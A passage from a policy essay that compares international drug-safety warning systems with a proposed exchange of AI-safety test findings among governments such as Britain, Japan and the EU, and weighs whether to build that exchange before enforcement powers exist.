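Important drugs come from many countries. Thalidomide was German, clioquinol Swiss, benfluorex French and avacopan American. A regulator that needs help with a foreign company one year may be asked for help with a domestic one the next, so each has a reason to help the others.

Most frontier AI models come from the United States or China, so Britain will often want information about American models, while American officials will rarely need to ask about British ones. Britain can offer skilled testing in return, and American companies want customers in Europe and Japan. But if the United States stops cooperating, as it briefly did over AISI's access in 2026, it loses less than its partners do.

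China is not in the Network, although anyone can download its open-weight models. Testers can examine these models without China's help, but they have no regular channel for telling Chinese officials about a danger that only the maker can fix, and an American tester might not want to tell them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could act as an honest broker in technical work on AI safety because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. Passing warnings between China and the United States would be much harder. China would have reason to doubt the neutrality of a close American ally, and the United States might object if Britain sent China anything about an American model. Britain could more easily start by sending warnings about Chinese models directly to the companies that make them.

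### One finding, followed through the drug system

Suppose AISI is testing an American company's model three weeks before its release. In 3 of 20 runs, the model gives an answer that could help somebody cause serious biological harm. An expert reads the three answers and thinks the danger is real. The table shows what would happen to this finding at each step used to handle a suspected drug harm.

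| Step | For a drug | For the AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds the danger and checks that it is plausible | Regulators and UMC screen reports and read the cases | Exists, if the company lets testers in |
| The maker hears of it | The regulator or UMC contacts the company | Exists |
| Other governments hear of it | Signals from UMC, regular calls and EU notifications | Governments could create this by agreement |
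| They see confidential details | Confidentiality arrangements | Agreement is enough for a severity grade, but companies' secrets may need a law |
| A second body checks the finding | Other regulators compare it with their own cases | Agreement is enough if the company cooperates. Otherwise this needs a law, which the EU has |
| The maker tells each government what it knows | Compulsory reports | Needs a law |
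| Each government decides whether to restrict the product | Restriction, suspension or no action | Exists in the EU, though barely tried. Elsewhere it mostly needs a law |
| A joint decision binds several countries | The EU's referral procedure | The Commission can already act for the whole EU. Anything wider needs a treaty |

At present, AISI would tell the company and work with it on a fix. If the fix worked, people in other countries would be safer without knowing why. If the fix failed and the company released the model on schedule, the Japanese government might learn of the danger from a public report weeks later, or from its own tests.

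With an agreement in place, AISI could send Japan and the EU a severity grade the next day. The Japanese testers would ask the company for access. If the company agreed, AISI could send them the test as code. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Japan could then repeat and vary the test within the week. Both governments would have about two weeks to take precautions and press the company together.

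Agreement alone would not stop the release. Only the EU, among the governments AISI had warned, would have a law designed for the purpose, and its 36 evaluators would have to work quickly. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. If the company refused to delay, the Commission could try to keep the model off the European market, but British and Japanese customers might still be able to use it. The British government could do little except warn people, even though its own testers had found the danger.

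### Whether to build the exchange before the powers

Supporters of starting now can point to the history of drug regulation. Countries began pooling reports in 1968, and the EMA and the FDA began exchanging confidential information in 2003, without any power to make another country act. The Pharmacovigilance Cluster still has no such power. In each case, officials learned whom to call and how far to trust them long before the next emergency. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that the AI rules taking shape now will be hard to revise if a major incident forces governments to act under pressure.

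An exchange could also help justify new powers. The Future Society's report recommends that governments keep systematic records of AI incidents, partly as evidence for stronger oversight. A record showing that companies ignored four of ten serious warnings would make a better case for a law than a hypothetical example.

Critics can point out that thalidomide stayed on sale in Canada and Japan for months after officials there had heard the warning. The Future Society writes in its report that reporting requirements without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them". It also doubts that regulators usually have the expertise to interpret what companies tell them or the authority to act on it. The Forum, which has very different interests, agrees that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. Ministers could also present a monthly call between testers as proof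 that they had dealt with the problem, and put off legislation.

The thalidomide comparison supports the critics less than it seems to. Canada already had the power to stop sales but judged badly. A government that receives an AI warning can repair its networks and prepare its hospitals as well as consider a ban, whereas the main protection against thalidomide was to stop women taking it.

The EU's new powers give the critics a better argument. The EU can fine a company or ask it to recall a model, so a company may stop giving AISI its models if AISI sends its findings to the EU. AISI would then have fewer findings to share. Medicines regulators don't face this problem because they control access to the market.

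Governments could reduce that risk by limiting how they use each other's warnings, much as Forum members accept limits on how they use each other's information. The Commission could treat AISI's warning as a reason to run its own evaluation but not as evidence for a fine. Companies would still face consequences in Europe for a dangerous model, but only after Europe's own evaluators confirmed the danger.

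With that rule, the case for starting now is stronger than the case for waiting. A severity grade is easy to send, and some of the governments that receive it can take useful precautions the same day. The testers could begin with a one-year trial among a few allies and record how many warnings they sent, what each recipient did, and whether any company withheld its next model from testing. If companies did start withholding models, that would be a strong argument for making access compulsory.
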